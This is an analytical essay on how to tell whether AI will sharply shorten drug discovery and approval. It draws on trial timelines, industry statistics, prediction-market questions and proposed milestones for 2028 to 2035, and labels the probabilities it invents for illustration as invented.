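Rentosertib reached its first human trial about 30 months after Insilico Medicine's software proposed its target, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. This was quick but within the usual range for laboratory and animal work. The company plans to enroll the last patient by November 2028, have first results by December 2029, apply for approval by March 2030 and receive it by September 2030, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). If it meets every date, the drug will have taken 10 to 11 years from target to approval, compared with about 13 for an ordinary drug.

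Recruitment takes more than two years of that plan. With about 50 hospitals and 320 patients, each hospital needs to find only one patient every four months. An AI that could find eligible patients much faster should noticeably shorten recruitment in trials like this one.

Recruitment has slowed across the industry, from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The number of new trials has barely changed. *IQVIA 2025 report sizes up trends in new drug launches, other areas* (Levy) gives 5,316 trial starts for 2019 and 5,318 for 2024. *Clinical Trials Day 2026* (Kartal Allen, 2026) reports a 1.3% rise in the first quarter of 2026 over the same quarter a year earlier.

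More trials would not always mean more progress. Obesity trial starts have risen more than fivefold in a decade, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026), largely because the new weight-loss drugs succeeded and competitors followed. A rise in trials of drugs that act in new ways would be better evidence of progress. If AI chose drugs very well, companies might get more medicines from fewer trials, so it makes sense to consider the number of trials together with the success rate.

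The total length of clinical development responds slowly to advances in AI. Most of the drugs that finished in 2025 entered trials around 2015, when AI had little part in them. The median also varies considerably for other reasons. Applied Clinical Trials gives 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025, so a drop in a single year would not be enough to show that AI had sped up development.

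Shorter trials could also come from lower standards. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that companies will probably push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for no traditional trial of benefit. The same problem applies to the surrogate endpoints the FDA has relied on, which it lists publicly. A longer list is a good sign only if later studies confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

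### Indicators to watch

The table lists indicators in the order in which they should become informative. The values for each path are rough judgements, not published forecasts.

| Indicator and when to read it | Present value | Fast path | Slow path | Who publishes it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rankings of unpublished laboratory results; from now | Best score 0.48 on public tasks | Above 0.8 by 2028 | 0.5 to 0.8 | Tu and colleagues | The AI finds the answers online; cells are not patients |
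| AI predictions of trial results; from now | About 74% right on one type of question, with older models | 85% or more on new drugs by 2029 | 65% to 78% | Wang and colleagues | Easy trials; remembered results |
| Time from target to first human dose; 2028 | About 30 months for rentosertib | Usually under a year | 1.5 to 3 years | Companies | They choose the starting date and publicise their fastest cases |
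| Trials started per year; 2028 | About 5,300 | 8,000 or more by 2030, unless success rates soar | 5,000 to 6,500 | IQVIA Institute | Many near-copies of successful drugs |
| Phase II success of AI-discovered drugs; 2030 | About 40% in very few trials; no better than similar companies' drugs in IQVIA's comparison | 50% or more in at least 40 trials | About 30% | IQVIA Institute and academic reviews | Loose definitions; well-known targets |
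| New surrogate endpoints for slow diseases; 2030 | Bone density took 12 years of work | Several, including one for preventing Alzheimer's | One or two | FDA | Regulators accept weak ones |
| Median clinical development time; 2032 | 10 years | Under 6 years | 8 to 10 years | IQVIA Institute | Includes drugs begun long ago; lower standards |
| New drugs per year; 2034 | 79 worldwide, 30 of them the first of their kind | 200 or more, mostly the first of their kind | 70 to 120 | IQVIA Institute | Ignores how much each drug helps |
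| Death rates by disease; 2035 | US cancer death rate falling about 1.3% a year | Falling 10% or more a year | Falling 1% to 3% a year | National statistics offices | Less smoking; earlier diagnosis; patients who are already ill |

The evidence in the early rows can count against the fast path more strongly than it can count in favor. An AI that can't predict a laboratory experiment is unlikely to deliver decades of medical progress in ten years, but even one that predicts such experiments perfectly could leave the world on the slow path if clinical trials stayed slow. The evidence in the last rows can confirm the fast path, but it will arrive after most of the ten years have passed.

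The early indicators are still worth following, because people have to decide before 2035 how many trial sites to build and which rules to change.

### Popular evidence that barely separates the paths

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027, the news will attract a lot of attention, but the drug's good Phase III results make approval likely on both paths. If it has a 92% chance on the fast path and a 90% chance on the slow one, approval raises a 20% estimate to 20.4%. (These two chances are again invented.)

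The number of AI-discovered drug candidates will probably rise on both the fast and slow paths, and more candidates have not so far led to more approvals. Money raised is no better as evidence, because investors could reasonably fund companies such as Isomorphic Labs even if AI only made drug discovery somewhat cheaper.

High benchmark scores are weak evidence unless the AI could not have seen the answers. Fezzi's cancer trials show how much scores can differ between answers the AI could have seen and answers it could not. Even when the AI has not seen the answers, a biology exam mostly measures knowledge people already have, while the forecasts depend on discovering things nobody knows yet.

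A lack of cures for major diseases by the end of 2029 will also be weak evidence against the fast path, because a cure that soon is unlikely even on that path. Suppose the chance of a cure for a major disease by then is 2% on the fast path and 0.1% on the slow one. If we initially give the fast path a 20% probability, that falls only to 19.7% if no cure appears, but rises to 83% if one does, because a cure was 20 times as likely on the fast path.

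### What prediction markets and tournaments ask

The most useful existing question is Barnett's *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?* on Metaculus, which 18 forecasters answered. In October 2024 their combined median was 58, with half of the probability between 35 and 102. The FDA now approves about 50 new drugs a year, so the forecasters expected a modest rise. They gave a 2.2% chance of more than 1,000 approvals. Their answers suggest very roughly a one in ten chance of 200 or more, the sort of number the fast path would probably require. The forecast is two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

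Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has several questions about AI-discovered drugs. Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* covers the period to the end of 2030. In July 2025 it stood at:

| AI-generated drugs approved by the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| 1 to 5 | 47% |
| 6 to 10 | 12% |
| 11 to 100 | 15% |
| More than 100 | 5% |

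Under the strict definition, AI must have helped create the molecule itself, so using AI to choose a target doesn't count. Very few people had bet on the question. The 5% chance of more than 100 approvals looks too high, because nearly all those drugs would have needed to be in trials already. One to five approvals would fit either path.

Another Manifold price from July 2025 implied a 55% chance that the FDA would approve an AI-developed cure for a previously incurable major illness before 2030. That also looks far too high, since human trials and review usually take more than eight years. Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* stood at 14% that July and was still at 9% in December, with less than a month left, but the FDA approved no such drug by the deadline.

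Bettors have been too pessimistic as well. In July 2025, bettors on Manifold's *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system* gave a 19% chance that such a drug would pass Phase I by the end of the year. The market later resolved to "yes" because of the asthma antibody GB-0895. The person who settled it relied on the registration of a Phase III trial and a confident press release. A stricter judge might have asked for evidence of how much the AI had contributed.

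Other questions test single steps:

- In February 2026 the drug company Roche asked forecasters on Good Judgment Open (2026) about first applications for human trials by Absci, Insilico Medicine, Isomorphic Labs and Recursion. The FDA keeps such applications confidential, so the answer depends partly on what the companies announce.
- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application* asks whether the agency will let a human trial begin by the end of 2035 with laboratory evidence from computer simulations alone. This would be a striking change, but RAND did not score the answers, and forecasting closed in February 2025.

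Neither these questions nor LEAP's question about AI's share of new-drug sales separates the paths well. A better question would be how many drugs that act in a new way the FDA will approve in 2035. Another could be how long the median drug entering trials in 2029 will take to reach approval.

### If the ten-year forecasts are right

For a disease to be a thing of the past by the end of 2036, a drug would need approval by the end of 2034, even if worldwide rollout took only two years, which would be extraordinarily fast. At today's pace of trials and review, the drug would have had to enter human trials by about September 2026. If trials took half as long, it could enter them as late as mid-2030.

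Shimabukuro (2026), in an essay written with help from ChatGPT, cites a count of 158 candidate Alzheimer's treatments in trials, 36 of them in Phase III. Unless trials speed up, any treatment that ends the disease by 2036 is almost certainly already among those 158. So a forecaster who expects AI to invent such a treatment by then must also expect much faster trials, and should be able to point to them by 2030.

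Cancer deaths are the clearest measure of what "relics of the past" would require. Shimabukuro quotes the American Cancer Society's estimate of 626,140 deaths in the United States in 2026, and a death rate 34% below its 1991 peak. A 90% fall in ten years would require a drop of about 21% every year. If the decline didn't begin until 2031, it would have to be about 32% a year to meet the same deadline.

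| By the end of | Expected if the ten-year forecasts are right | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI predicts most unpublished laboratory results well. Drugs usually reach a first human trial within a year of the choice of target. Trials of new kinds of drugs are rising quickly. | Scores for laboratory predictions are still near 0.5. Trial starts are still near 5,300 a year, and recruitment still takes more than 16 months. |
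| 2030 | AI-discovered drugs pass Phase II at least half the time. Treatments with very large benefits are in their main trials for cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's and mental illness. | The Phase II pass rate is still about 30% after 40 or more trials. New drugs still bring small gains over old ones. |
| 2035 | Regulators approve several times as many new drugs as today. Cancer deaths are less than half their 2026 level and falling fast. | Regulators approve 50 to 80 new drugs a year, and cancer deaths fall by 1% to 3% a year. |

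The Phase II test in 2030 is probably the most informative. Liu calculates that if 30% of drugs ordinarily pass, a company needs 6 successes in 10 trials or 10 in 20 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. In 40 trials, 20 successes would almost certainly mean that AI-discovered drugs were better than ordinary ones, while 12 would make a true pass rate of 50% very unlikely.

Amodei's claim that very effective drugs could go from start to finish in about a year needs a separate test, because work on such a drug could begin as late as 2033 and still meet the deadline. If one-year development is realistic outside an epidemic, there should be at least one example by 2030. If there isn't, it would be hard to justify expecting many in the following few years.

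Missing all three sets of milestones would sink the forecast in the video, though not necessarily the one from 2024.

### If the sceptics are right

Most sceptics have given few numbers, so a fair test has to include some for them. Someone who expects the slow path should expect AI-discovered drugs to keep passing Phase II about 30% of the time until 2030, clinical development to take 8 to 10 years, and the number of new drugs to stay below about 120 a year in 2035. Predicting only that nobody will cure cancer by 2028 is too easy, since many people who expect the fast path would agree.

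If AI can, by the end of 2028, reliably predict which untested drugs will help patients, that would be strong evidence against the slow forecasts. Liu expects this ability to come last, and expects regulators to want repeated proof of it before they change their rules. Two or three correct predictions would not be enough, but 20 in a row across several diseases would be hard to dismiss.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics by 2030 would be a drug for a common chronic disease that went from first human dose to approval in under two years, with full safety data and outside an emergency. A single such drug might be an exception, as sotorasib was in lung cancer, but five would suggest that Amodei was right about how much a better drug can shorten a trial.

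AI did not discover the tuberculosis vaccine M72, but the vaccine can help test the claim that delivery will stay slow. Its Phase III trial ends once 110 volunteers have developed tuberculosis, which Metaculus' forecasters expect around mid-2028. They expect another one to two years between the results and a licence. If regulators licensed a successful vaccine within three months of the results and tens of millions of people received it by 2030, that would suggest the steps after discovery can go faster than the sceptics believe.

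Lauterbach's forecast would be close to failing if, by 2035, doctors could cure most cancers or prevent Alzheimer's in most people who would otherwise get it. Deaths from these diseases might not have fallen much by then, because many patients would already be too ill to benefit. For Alzheimer's, new diagnoses would be a better measure than deaths.

Even if the ten-year forecasts fail, progress may not take until 2100. If regulators were approving 150 new drugs a year by 2035 and cancer deaths were falling by 4% a year, both sides would have been wrong. At that rate, cancer deaths would halve in 17 years, which is too slow for Amodei's deadline but about three times as fast as the decline since 1991.
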